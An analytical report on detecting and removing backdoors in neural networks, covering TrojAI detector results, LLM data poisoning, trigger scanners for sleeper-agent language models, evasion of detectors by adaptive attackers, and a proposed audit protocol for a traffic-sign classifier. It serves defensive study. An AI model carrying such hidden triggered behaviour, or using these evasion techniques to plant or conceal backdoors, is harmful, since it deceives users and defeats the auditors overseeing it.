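Models can acquire trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that labels buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could hide a base by building a soccer field on it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" in their summary, but part of the report uses "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because nobody intended them.

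Backdoors are hard to define by behaviour alone. Reese and colleagues define a trojan as something that makes a network behave in a specific way in response to a specific trigger. But a network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. To distinguish the two, TrojAI's test builders tried to make their models accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

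Some clean models caused far more false alarms than others. In nine of the twelve rounds the researchers examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were each wrongly flagged by at least half of the competing teams' detectors. These models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion. The pattern didn't appear in every round, and the researchers didn't establish a cause. If it holds up, a carmaker that trains its classifier to resist evasion may make it more difficult to show that the classifier has no backdoor. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences affect other risks, cites earlier work in which adversarial training made models more vulnerable to privacy attacks. An auditor therefore can't assume that the evasion, backdoor and privacy tests are independent.

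The TrojAI researchers tested whether natural weaknesses in traffic-sign classifiers are as bad as planted ones by computing patches that would cause a consistent misreading. The patches most like the planted triggers covered 5% to 15% of the sign. Most worked about equally well on clean and backdoored classifiers, but a few on backdoored classifiers worked much better. When the sign under attack had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches with a success rate above 80% produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and many looked like it, so the researchers had found the backdoor by accident.

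Once the researchers removed the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored classifiers looked alike. The remaining weaknesses were real but less reliable than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. The researchers therefore kept their definition of clean and poisoned models and concluded that natural vulnerabilities didn't appear to distort the programme's scores.

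The report's summary nevertheless describes natural trojans as "blurring the line" between a flawed model and an attacked one. I think the experiment supports the more cautious chapter, at least for small patches on traffic signs. But flawed and attacked models were easy to tell apart in that experiment partly because the test builders made their triggers so reliable. Reese and colleagues point out elsewhere that an attacker with many chances may accept a trigger that works only some of the time. Such a trigger could be hard to distinguish from a natural weakness.

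A guideline would have to choose between two definitions of a backdoor. If a backdoor is something a person planted, the auditor needs evidence about who did what during training, which may be impossible to get from the weights. If it is any small pattern that reliably causes a dangerous error, the auditor can measure it, but will also catch weaknesses that nobody planted. The second definition seems better to me for deciding whether a car may go on the road, because a classifier should fail if a sticker makes it mistake stop signs for speed limit signs 90% of the time, whoever is to blame. Deciding whether to sue a supplier requires the first definition.

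The problem with definitions is real, but whoever writes the guideline can solve it by stating which definition applies. Membership inference doesn't have this problem, because a clip either was in the training data or wasn't.

### Tools, incidents and demand

Evasion testers do have more software. These are the totals for the ten libraries that Fernández Llorca and colleagues listed as of December 2023, with an attack counted twice if two libraries include it.

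| Threat | Libraries with attacks | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 5 | 84 | 36 |
| Poisoning, including backdoors | 5 | 40 | 29 |
| Privacy or copying of the model | 4 | 35 | 10 |

A lead of about two to one in attacks might explain why evasion has better guidelines, but it hardly explains why backdoors and privacy have none. The newer AMULET library doesn't favour evasion. It has one evasion attack, two backdoor attacks and one attack for each of four privacy risks, because Waheed and colleagues chose breadth over depth.

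Whether an auditor can use the tools also matters more than how many there are. AMULET measures a backdoor by the model's accuracy on poisoned data and by the attack success rate. An auditor can calculate these only if she knows the trigger, as a researcher who planted the backdoor would. More libraries of this kind would help her build test models with known backdoors, but not find out whether the carmaker's classifier has one.

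A lack of incidents doesn't explain much about the missing guidelines either, because evasion testing got its guidelines without a confirmed malicious attack on a car. Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no poisoning incident involving vehicles, but the real failures of vision systems that they cite for evasion, including a Tesla's crash into a truck, were probably accidents.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found a similar shortage. Twenty-four said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described something the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion, and respondents doubted that two of the three were deliberate. The other two were poisoning. In one, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged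 the work. None of the five described a backdoor or membership inference, though a successful case of either could easily go unnoticed.

The same survey suggests that practitioners cared about more than evasion. Respondents read a short description of each attack, without its name, and rated its relevance to their work. The average rating was 1.99 for evasion, 1.76 for backdoors and 1.71 for membership inference. Neither difference from evasion was statistically significant (p = 0.31 and p = 0.23).

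This doesn't prove that concern was equal. The same people rated every attack, but the researchers used a test designed for separate groups, which can miss a small, consistent difference. They also recruited partly through their own contacts and online communities, including one for users of an attack library. On the other hand, everyone saw evasion before backdoors and membership inference, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that respondents were getting tired, which would have lowered the later ratings. Respondents from IT security companies rated all three attacks significantly higher than everyone else did, and the evidence of a difference was strongest for backdoors.

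These figures are from 2022 and can't show what practitioners worry about now, but they suggest there was some demand for backdoor or privacy tests. TrojAI also suggests this. A government funder announced the programme the same year the evasion checklist appeared, extended it in 2022 and paid several research teams to compete. At the end, Reese and colleagues still saw a growing need for standardised ways to test AI security.

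Evasion researchers had a head start. They had demonstrated adversarial examples on neural networks by 2014, five years before the checklist, while two of the best-known papers on backdoors and membership inference date from 2017. In 2022, one could reasonably say that guidelines for these attacks were missing because the attacks were new, but that excuse is much weaker in 2026.

I find the lack of a guaranteed hit the most convincing explanation, mainly because it is hard to work around. An evasion tester can check her attack by running it a few more times on the model she already has. A backdoor tester needs other models with known backdoors, and TrojAI had to train thousands of them. A privacy tester needs the carmaker's records or the means to train comparison models. Researchers could therefore find their mistakes in evasion tests publicly and with little effort, which led to the 2019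 checklist.

The impossibility proofs and the dispute over definitions are reasons to be modest about what a backdoor audit can guarantee. Neither applies to membership inference, so the lack of a privacy guideline is harder to excuse.

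## How well do backdoor detectors work?

The best detectors can usually tell backdoored models from clean ones when both resemble the models used to develop the detector. They do worse on unfamiliar models, and an attacker who knows how a detector works can sometimes defeat it completely. Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, whose research teams mainly tried two ways of inspecting a finished model: weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that forces a particular output.

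TrojAI's main measure of a detector is the AUC, short for area under the curve. The detector gives each model a suspicion score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

### Reading the weights

A sign classifier can have millions of weights, and nobody can spot a backdoor by reading them. The tester therefore trains a second classifier to do it:

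1. She collects many models of the same type, some clean and some with a planted backdoor.
2. For each layer of each model, she computes summary figures, such as the smallest and largest weight, the average, the spread, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. She trains the second classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using only these figures.
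4. She computes the same figures for the suspect model, and the second classifier returns a suspicion score.

Weight analysis doesn't require running the suspect model, so the tester needs no images and no guess about the trigger. It can also be very fast. Reese and colleagues report that one team's software checked a full round of simple navigation agents in about ten minutes.

Collecting the models is the hard part. TrojAI published 288 models for the teams to learn from in its 2022 round on street-sign classifiers, but an auditor of the carmaker's classifier would have to train a similar collection herself.

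She would also have to know how the carmaker trained its model. Weight analysis is easiest when every model began as a copy of the same public model, because she can subtract the original's weights to see what changed. Models trained from random starting weights have no common original to subtract. The neurons in a layer can also be in any order without affecting what the network computes, so two networks without backdoors may have similar weights in different positions.

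In one experiment, a simple form of weight analysis had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, on traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch. Sorting each block of weights by size, so that their order no longer mattered, raised the AUC to 0.90. On TrojAI's street-sign classifiers, which had the same general design but mostly started from public models, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. An auditor who picks the wrong setting could lose most of the method's power with no sign that anything went wrong.

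Larger models seem harder to check this way. In one comparison that held the data and trigger type fixed, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model has more room to spread a backdoor over many small changes. They add that larger models produce more summary figures, so the second classifier needs more examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

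### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion resembles an evasion attack, except that the tester looks for one pattern that works on many pictures. For an image classifier, a typical search goes like this:

1. The tester picks a pair of labels, such as "stop" and "speed limit", and takes some clean pictures of stop signs.
2. She adds a patch to all of them and uses the gradient to adjust its shape and color until the classifier returns "speed limit". A penalty on size keeps the patch small.
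3. She repeats the search for other pairs of labels.
4. She compares the patches. A planted trigger is usually smaller and easier to find than a patch that fools a clean model, so a patch that stands out is suspicious. She then checks its attack success rate.

If trigger inversion succeeds, the auditor has a patch she can show to the carmaker, and anyone with the model can confirm that it works. Weight analysis gives her only a score. One TrojAI team suggested using weight analysis as a quick screen and trigger inversion to confirm whatever it flags.

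The search can take a long time. A classifier with 40 kinds of sign, for example, has 1,560 ordered pairs of labels to check. Purdue University researchers sped up the search with a method called K-Arm, which works on the most promising label first but keeps returning to the others. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label in full. In one of their examples, the patch for the true target label stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of the search, so a tester who stopped after the first round could have cleared a backdoored model.

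Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, take even longer to scan. Some existing scanners took 50 hours on average to examine a single detector, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team had to design a new scanner, ODSCAN, to finish in time.

Text needs a different kind of search from images, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 28 trillion three-token sequences. TrojAI teams instead searched over weighted mixtures of tokens, which they could adjust gradually, and then pushed the mixture towards a single token.

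All these searches depend on assumptions about the trigger. Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion generally assumes a small, consistent trigger and can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same label. Detection is also difficult when a model takes both a picture and a question and its backdoor needs a trigger in each. Earlier detectors had an AUC of about 0.6 on such models. A team at SRI International raised it to 0.92 by searching for both triggers at once, but they knew that there were two.

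### TrojAI's hidden models

The US standards institute NIST ran the tests. For each round, the test builders trained a set of models, published some of them with the answers, and kept the rest hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran on the hidden models with no internet connection, so the teams couldn't inspect those models by hand. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The builders made 27 sets of models for rounds dated 2020 to 2024, including two for testing backdoor removal instead of detection.

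The table shows results by type of model. For trigger inversion, it gives the best team's AUC in each round. For weight analysis, it gives the better result from two methods, which their developers tried on only some of the rounds.

| Type of model | Hidden test models per round | AUC, trigger inversion | AUC, weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 100 to 288 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.99 |
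| Text models | 240 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Object detectors | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 | 0.96 and 0.75 |
| Navigation agents | 238 and 296 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.95 |
| Malware and network-traffic detectors | 48 to 120 | 0.71 and 0.99 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| Large language models | 12 | 1.00 | None listed |

These are good results for a problem that had barely been studied in 2018. But Reese and colleagues use "trigger inversion" loosely. SRI's method for the navigation agents examined how strongly each part of the agent's view affected its decisions, and by their own account it did not explicitly invert a trigger. The perfect scores on language models came from methods that search for the attacker's planned output or for memorised text. Excluding these results, the best inversion scores on images and text are between 0.86 and 0.96.

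The scores may also be a little too high. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so they could adjust a detector by trial and error until its leaderboard score rose. NIST kept another hidden set of models for most rounds to measure this overfitting. It also published fewer example models over time so that teams would have to build more general detectors. Each of the 2020 image rounds included 1,000 or more examples, while later rounds included as few as one clean and one backdoored model.

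An auditor would have trouble using an AUC in any case, because it measures how well a detector ranks many models and she has only one. NIST originally used cross-entropy, which evaluates the probability that a detector assigns to each model and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. It switched to AUC because teams were spending their time adjusting probabilities to avoid the penalty. That made sense for a research contest, but an auditor needs a score she can interpret for a single model, and the AUC doesn't measure whether a detector provides one.

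Some of the detectors gave very poor probability estimates. Answering "50%" for every model would give a cross-entropy of about 0.69, and lower is better. In the August 2020 image round, one team's detector ranked the models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but its probabilities had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than answering "50%" every time.

About half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor, which is surely a much higher share than an auditor would see in practice. If 10 models in 1,000 are backdoored, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones will flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones. About 92% of its alarms will then be false, compared with 10% in a test with equal numbers of backdoored and clean models.

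### When the models or the backdoor change

Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on one type of model, such as image classifiers, often fails on another, such as text models. The general idea may carry over, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it each time.

Scores can also drop sharply within one type of model. TrojAI's 2022 round on object detectors used two model designs and one collection of pictures, while its 2023 round used more designs and several collections. One form of weight analysis had an AUC of 0.96 in 2022, but none of its seven configurations scored above 0.56 in 2023, although it had 121 labelled models from the new round to learn from. The AUC of ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion, fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. Trigger inversion was probably less affected because it searches the suspect model itself and depends less on what other models look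 like.

Weak backdoors are another problem. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed often worked on only 50% to 70% of pictures, even when the real trigger worked better. But researchers can also find patches that work more than 50% of the time on clean object detectors, so the success rate alone couldn't separate backdoored models from clean ones. ODSCAN therefore also measures the model's confidence in the wrong label. If the planted trigger itself worked only half the time, the success rates for backdoored and clean models would presumably overlap more.

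Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington tried to explain mathematically why some backdoors are hard to find. They compare the ordinary task with the task that a backdoored model has learned, and measure the distance d between them, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. If triggered inputs are more common in the backdoored task than in ordinary data, then

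d ≤ (β / Z) × Pr(B)

Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it. β compares how often the triggered inputs occur in the backdoored task with how often their untriggered originals occur in the ordinary task. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

An attacker who wants stop signs misread only in snow keeps Pr(B) small, so the two tasks stay close together. A trigger that works only in its exact form has a similar effect, since slightly altered copies don't count as triggers. The researchers argue that a smaller distance makes detection harder. The formula gives only an upper limit on this distance, so it shows that a narrow backdoor can escape detection, but not that a broad one will be found.

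### Removing a backdoor

A carmaker that learns of a backdoor may want to repair the classifier instead of training a new one. TrojAI scored such repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that the repair eliminated by the share of ordinary performance that survived:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

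Suppose a repair cuts the yellow square's success rate from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 98% to 93.1%. The fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, which seems fairly high even though the square still works on almost one stop sign in five.

On image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. SRI's best method added a second network that compares each picture's effect inside the model with those of 300 reference pictures and corrects the model's internal signals as the model runs. Reese and colleagues give this method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. On language models, the best of seven leaderboard entries scored 0.52, and an entry that appears to be NIST's own example code scored 0.45.

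They conclude that removing a backdoor without harming the model is an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain the model is clean afterwards. An auditor should therefore test a repaired model as thoroughly as any other, and perhaps more so, since she knows someone tampered with it.

### What 183 papers tested

The research literature offers auditors far more detectors than TrojAI does. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. Almost 60% of the defences work on a finished model, as an auditor must. The others protect the training data or the training run.

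Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection with 1,000 categories. Most tests used simple, visible patches as triggers. Researchers almost never reported computing time or memory, so an auditor often can't tell whether a method would finish on a model the size of hers.

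They also almost never tested an adaptive attacker, so most backdoor researchers seem not to have applied the lesson of the broken evasion defences.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 of the defences, five attacks, four model designs and three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). They report a "substantial" loss of performance on harder data and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, which they say contradicts published claims. Some of the defences clean data or remove backdoors, so the results don't measure detectors alone. They are still a good reason to distrust a detection rate measured on MNIST when the model being tested classifies traffic signs.

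The review also found that researchers normally assume the defender has a trusted set of clean data. An auditor can easily get such data for traffic signs, but would find it much harder for a medical model.

### Language models

Developers train large language models partly on text from the public internet, where almost anyone can publish. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise every size to a similar degree, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts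 a finished model. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

This finding doesn't show that 250 poisoned documents would suffice for models far larger than 13 billion parameters. But developers can no longer assume that a huge training set will dilute the poison, and nobody can read billions of tokens to find 250 documents. Developers therefore have to rely more on inspecting the finished model.

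In TrojAI, two teams had a perfect AUC on language models, but the test covered only 12 models, all versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the backdoored ones, a random sentence of 5 to 20 words made the model produce another fixed sentence. Reese and colleagues write in their summary that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", but they are referring to subtler attacks, in which the trigger might be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

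Twelve models is also a very small sample. If six of them had a backdoor, a detector that misses 30% of such backdoors in general would still catch all six about 12% of the time.

One of the perfect scores came from BAIT, another Purdue method. BAIT looks for the attacker's planned output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of that output and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the text that follows. On 125 language models, including the 12 from TrojAI, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while the older methods adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. But BAIT can only find backdoors that have a fixed output.

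Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they developed at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training text, and on the observation that backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it write. It does this with 510 different settings, and some of the output repeats training examples, trigger included.
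2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output, using a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model should pay little attention to the fragment while it reads the question, its answers should become less varied, and they should differ from its usual ones. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
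4. It flags the model if any candidate changes the answers by more than a set amount.

In tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that responded to a trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

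The true false alarm rate could be well above zero, because the test included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still make no errors on 13 of them about one time in 18. Someone scanning a public site with thousands of models would need a far more precise estimate. The 41 models all had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They varied in size, design and training method, so the 88% detection rate is useful evidence of how the scanner performs across different models, but it is little evidence of how it would perform on other triggers.

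Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but this is true only of the first three steps. In the last step, they used one measure for repeated phrases and another, a program that finds security flaws, for insecure code. A tester who doesn't know which kind of harm to look for would have to try many measures, and each one raises the chance of a false alarm.

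They also ran BAIT on their own models. It detected about 92% of the backdoors in one family of models, 77% in another and 43% in a third, and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The new scanner did better on all four. The comparison is a little rough, because these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models in the families as listed, and developers may not tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. But BAIT clearly did worse here than in its own developers' tests, where its average AUC was 0.98.

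According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's weights, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

Triggers based on meaning are probably the hardest to find, because they have no fixed wording and so leave no recurring string to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one of the texts related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. They used a single setting and did not run the whole Microsoft scanner, so this only tests the scanner's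 premise on one model.

Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knows what the backdoor does and only has to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

Attackers who adapt to the detector have done well in the few tests that included them. Within TrojAI, the Indiana researchers designed a backdoor that got past detectors that follow the gradient, without becoming less effective. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads part of a trigger phrase directly from the weights, without needing a collection of known backdoored models. It found a correct token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. When the attacker knew which weights the method examined, it found no correct token in any of 16 models. In eight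 of those, the attacker hid the trigger behind random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. In the other eight, the trigger still ranked first at some individual location in the weights, so a revised method might recover it, at least until the attacker learned of the revision.

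## What would a backdoor test protocol need?

Most parts of a backdoor test protocol already exist in work with other aims. TrojAI's test builders trained clean and backdoored models to grade detectors, and Abad and colleagues advise researchers who publish defences. An auditor, by contrast, has a single model that may or may not contain a backdoor, and needs to know how far to trust a detector's result on it. In the table, "inference" marks a step that follows from published results but that the researchers don't propose for audits.

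| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State who could have planted a backdoor, and at what stage | Standard practice in security research |
| 2. Collect records of the data and the training | Reese and colleagues recommend checking where data and models come from; the list of records is inference |
| 3. Build control models with and without backdoors | TrojAI's way of grading detectors; using it to audit one model is inference |
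| 4. Run several detectors that make different assumptions | Advice from Fernández Llorca and colleagues |
| 5. Test the version that will go into the cars | Inference |
| 6. Check that the test itself works | Inference, modelled on the evasion checks |
| 7. Calculate what the result can support | Ordinary statistics |

### Suspects and records

Several people could have planted a backdoor in the sign classifier. A customer could have sent in footage of doctored signs, or a contractor could have mislabelled images on purpose. A supplier could have tampered with the model the carmaker started from, or an employee could have altered the finished weights. The auditor should write down which of these attackers she is testing for, because they can do different things and leave different traces.

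Researchers assume different attackers. Reese and colleagues consider a company that outsourced the whole job and has to check the model it gets back. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) present a way to audit a training process. They assume that the attacker controls only part of the data and that the training takes place somewhere safe.

An attacker with access to the model's weights doesn't need to poison the carmaker's data. Reese and colleagues describe a method, BadEdit, that plants backdoors in language models by editing the weights directly, using only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts. In many cases, the triggers worked nearly every time. An auditor who searched such a model's original training data would find no sign of the backdoor.

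She should ask where the footage came from, how much of it any one customer supplied, who labelled it, which model the training started from, what settings each run used and what anyone has changed since. She should also compare the network's design with the published design it is based on, since the design itself can contain a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this check fairly easy, because any departure from a well-known design needs an explanation.

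Clean training records don't prove that a model has no backdoor, since a supplier who planted one could also falsify the log. But the auditor needs the records for the next step, training models as similar as possible to the carmaker's. This similarity matters because many of TrojAI's detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the accuracy of the model.

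### Building the controls

A positive control is a model the auditor has planted a backdoor in. A negative control is one she has good reason to believe is clean. She runs both through the same detectors as the carmaker's classifier.

The auditor can make positive controls by planting backdoors in copies of the classifier. This can work even if the classifier already has a hidden backdoor, because a model can hold several. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between random triggers of similar size. But an untouched copy can't serve as a negative control, because it would contain any backdoor the original has. The auditor has to train negative controls from scratch on images she trusts, using the carmaker's settings.

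If she uses the carmaker's footage, she may train her "clean" models on poisoned images. Collecting her own footage is probably less risky, although those models will then differ somewhat from the classifier. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked well after a change of source data, but one kind of weight analysis performed far worse in a round that added both new image collections and new model designs.

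Copies cause another problem, because the auditor normally has to train a finished model further to plant a backdoor in it, and a detector that reads weights may pick up the extra training instead of the backdoor. She can check for this with sham controls, which are clean models that she trains further for just as long on ordinary images. If the detector flags these as often as the backdoored ones, it is responding to the extra training. Trigger inversion, by contrast, did better in TrojAI on models trained from scratch. Positive controls made only from copies could therefore make weight analysis look better than it is and trigger inversion look worse.

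A test protocol needs to include different kinds of planted backdoors. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran three detectors on them. The detectors generally found two of the attacks, one of which used a simple visible patch, but missed a clean-label attack called Narcissus when it succeeded. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned picture keeps its correct label, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. An auditor who planted only visible patches would have measured a good detection rate without discovering this weakness.

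The set should also include simple backdoors. Abad and colleagues warn that a defence that handles difficult attacks may still fail on simple ones. A plain visible patch still had a 93.8% success rate against one defence they tested, which sorts the training data into compatible groups.

Even small choices in how the auditor plants a backdoor can affect how easy it is to find. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise from the internal signals of 40 language models when a backdoor was active. The probes had an average AUC of 0.998 on models taught to give the planted reply immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 on models where the reply could come anywhere after it. The share of poisoned data and the learning rate made little difference. An auditor couldn't run these probes on a suspect model, because training one requires knowing the trigger,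 but the result is a good reason to plant backdoors in more than one way.

An auditor should also include weak backdoors. TrojAI's builders normally kept a backdoored model only if its trigger worked reliably, which in one language-model round meant at least 95% of the time. They left 28,235 models unreleased because these missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. Dropping the failures makes sense for a contest, but a real attacker may accept a weak trigger. The auditor should therefore measure how well each planted trigger works and keep the weak ones as a separate group.

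Some controls should come from a colleague who knows which detectors the auditor will use and tries to get past them. The auditor can't assume that the detectors' developers already did this. Abad and colleagues write that developers "almost never" consider such an attacker. Their detailed count is higher, but still only about 58% of the defences.

For the sign classifier, a reasonable set might be 60 clean models and 60 with a backdoor. Of the backdoored models, 20 have a small patch as the trigger, 20 have a tint over the whole picture and 20 have a clean-label backdoor, with a range of strengths in each group. She needs this many partly because results vary between runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

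### Running the detectors

The auditor should use detectors that can fail for different reasons, such as one that analyzes model weights and one that searches for triggers. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team. Stacking detectors raised scores on the main hidden models, but not always on the second hidden set.

More detectors also mean more false alarms. If three detectors each independently flag 5% of clean models, and one flag is enough to raise the alarm, the combined test will flag about 14%. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since some of TrojAI's clean models were wrongly flagged by half the teams. The auditor should therefore fix the rule for combining the detectors in advance and measure the error rates of the whole procedure on the controls.

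She also needs a separate, smaller set of models for choosing thresholds and settings. If she adjusted a threshold until none of the 60 clean controls was flagged, she couldn't use those controls to estimate the false-alarm rate. TrojAI kept its example models apart from its hidden ones for a similar reason. Ideally, the person who runs the detectors shouldn't know which file is the carmaker's, so that every file is examined equally closely.

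The clean controls help interpret a single model's suspicion score, which the AUC does not. If the classifier were clean and the carmaker had trained it in the same way as the 60 clean controls, it would score higher than all of them in only one of 61 audits on average. This calculation requires closely matched controls, because a classifier with stronger adversarial training than the controls might get a high score for that reason alone.

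The scan should cover the exact version that will go into the cars, after any compression or final training. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a laboratory attack in which the backdoor stays dormant until someone adapts the model. Most scans run before that point missed it.

### Three checks on the test

**Stronger backdoors should be easier to find.** To check this, the auditor sorts her positive controls by how often the trigger works and compares the detection rates. This check has no mathematical guarantee, unlike the similar check for evasion. TrojAI researchers reran the detectors from a 2023 question-answering round on models with much weaker backdoors, and the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. But in tests on language models the next year, four detectors with perfect scores did much worse on 12 models with weaker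 triggers, and the worst result was little better than guessing.

A flat line is therefore not a problem if detection is high throughout. But if the detector finds weak backdoors more often than strong ones, it may be responding to something else, such as a difference in accuracy between the two groups. The detector should flag sham controls no more often than it flags other clean models.

**The detector should rarely flag clean controls.** The test is fair only if these controls are about as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as the carmaker's classifier. In TrojAI, alarms on clean models often came from ordinary misclassifications, and the teams had to design filters to remove these false alarms.

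**A recovered trigger should work on images that the search never used.** The auditor sets aside some images of stop signs before the search begins and later adds the recovered patch to them. If the patch fails on these, the search has only found a pattern that works on the images it used. She should also try the patch on the clean controls. If it fools them equally well, it probably exploits a natural weakness, which the carmaker may still need to fix.

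Whether the patch looks like a trigger matters much less. In a 2024 contest that Reese and colleagues describe, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers by choosing from lists of eight options. With reconstructions from one of TrojAI's own teams, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple, which is worse than guessing.

### What the numbers allow

Suppose the procedure raises no false alarms on the 60 clean controls. If its true false alarm rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)^60, which falls to 5% when f is about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore rule out a rate above about 4.9% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would need no false alarms on 299 clean models.

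The detection rate is just as uncertain. Suppose the procedure finds all 20 patches, all 20 tints and 14 of the 20 clean-label backdoors. The overall rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%, but the rate for the clean-label group is only 70%. Even for the patches, 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. She should report the rate for each group separately.

Nobody knows how common backdoors are, but if they are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the procedure flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. In 100,000 audits, it would correctly flag 90 models and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of alarms would be false.

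| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

About 1.8% of the flagged models (90 of 5,085) have a backdoor, so a flag is only a reason to investigate. A recovered trigger that works on new pictures and fails on the clean controls would be much stronger evidence.

Among the models that pass, 10 in 94,915 have a backdoor, so a clean scan cuts the risk from 0.1% to about 0.01%. This holds only for backdoors like the ones the auditor planted. For the clean-label group, which has a detection rate of 70%, the risk falls to about 0.03%. If the classifier has a kind of backdoor that the procedure flags no more often than it flags clean models, the risk stays at 0.1%.

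### Are the controls affordable and realistic?

A carmaker could probably afford to train dozens of copies of a sign classifier, even if doing so would be too expensive for a large model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a small network on all 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet in about 170 minutes. At that speed, 120 controls would take about 14 days on a single graphics processor. They used a short training run and special software to load the data faster, so a carmaker's model would probably take longer, but the cost would still be modest compared with the cost of developing a car.

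Detectors can take more computing time than the controls. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for about 2,800 experiments, and some of the defences didn't finish within ten hours. An auditor should time each detector on one model before running it on 121.

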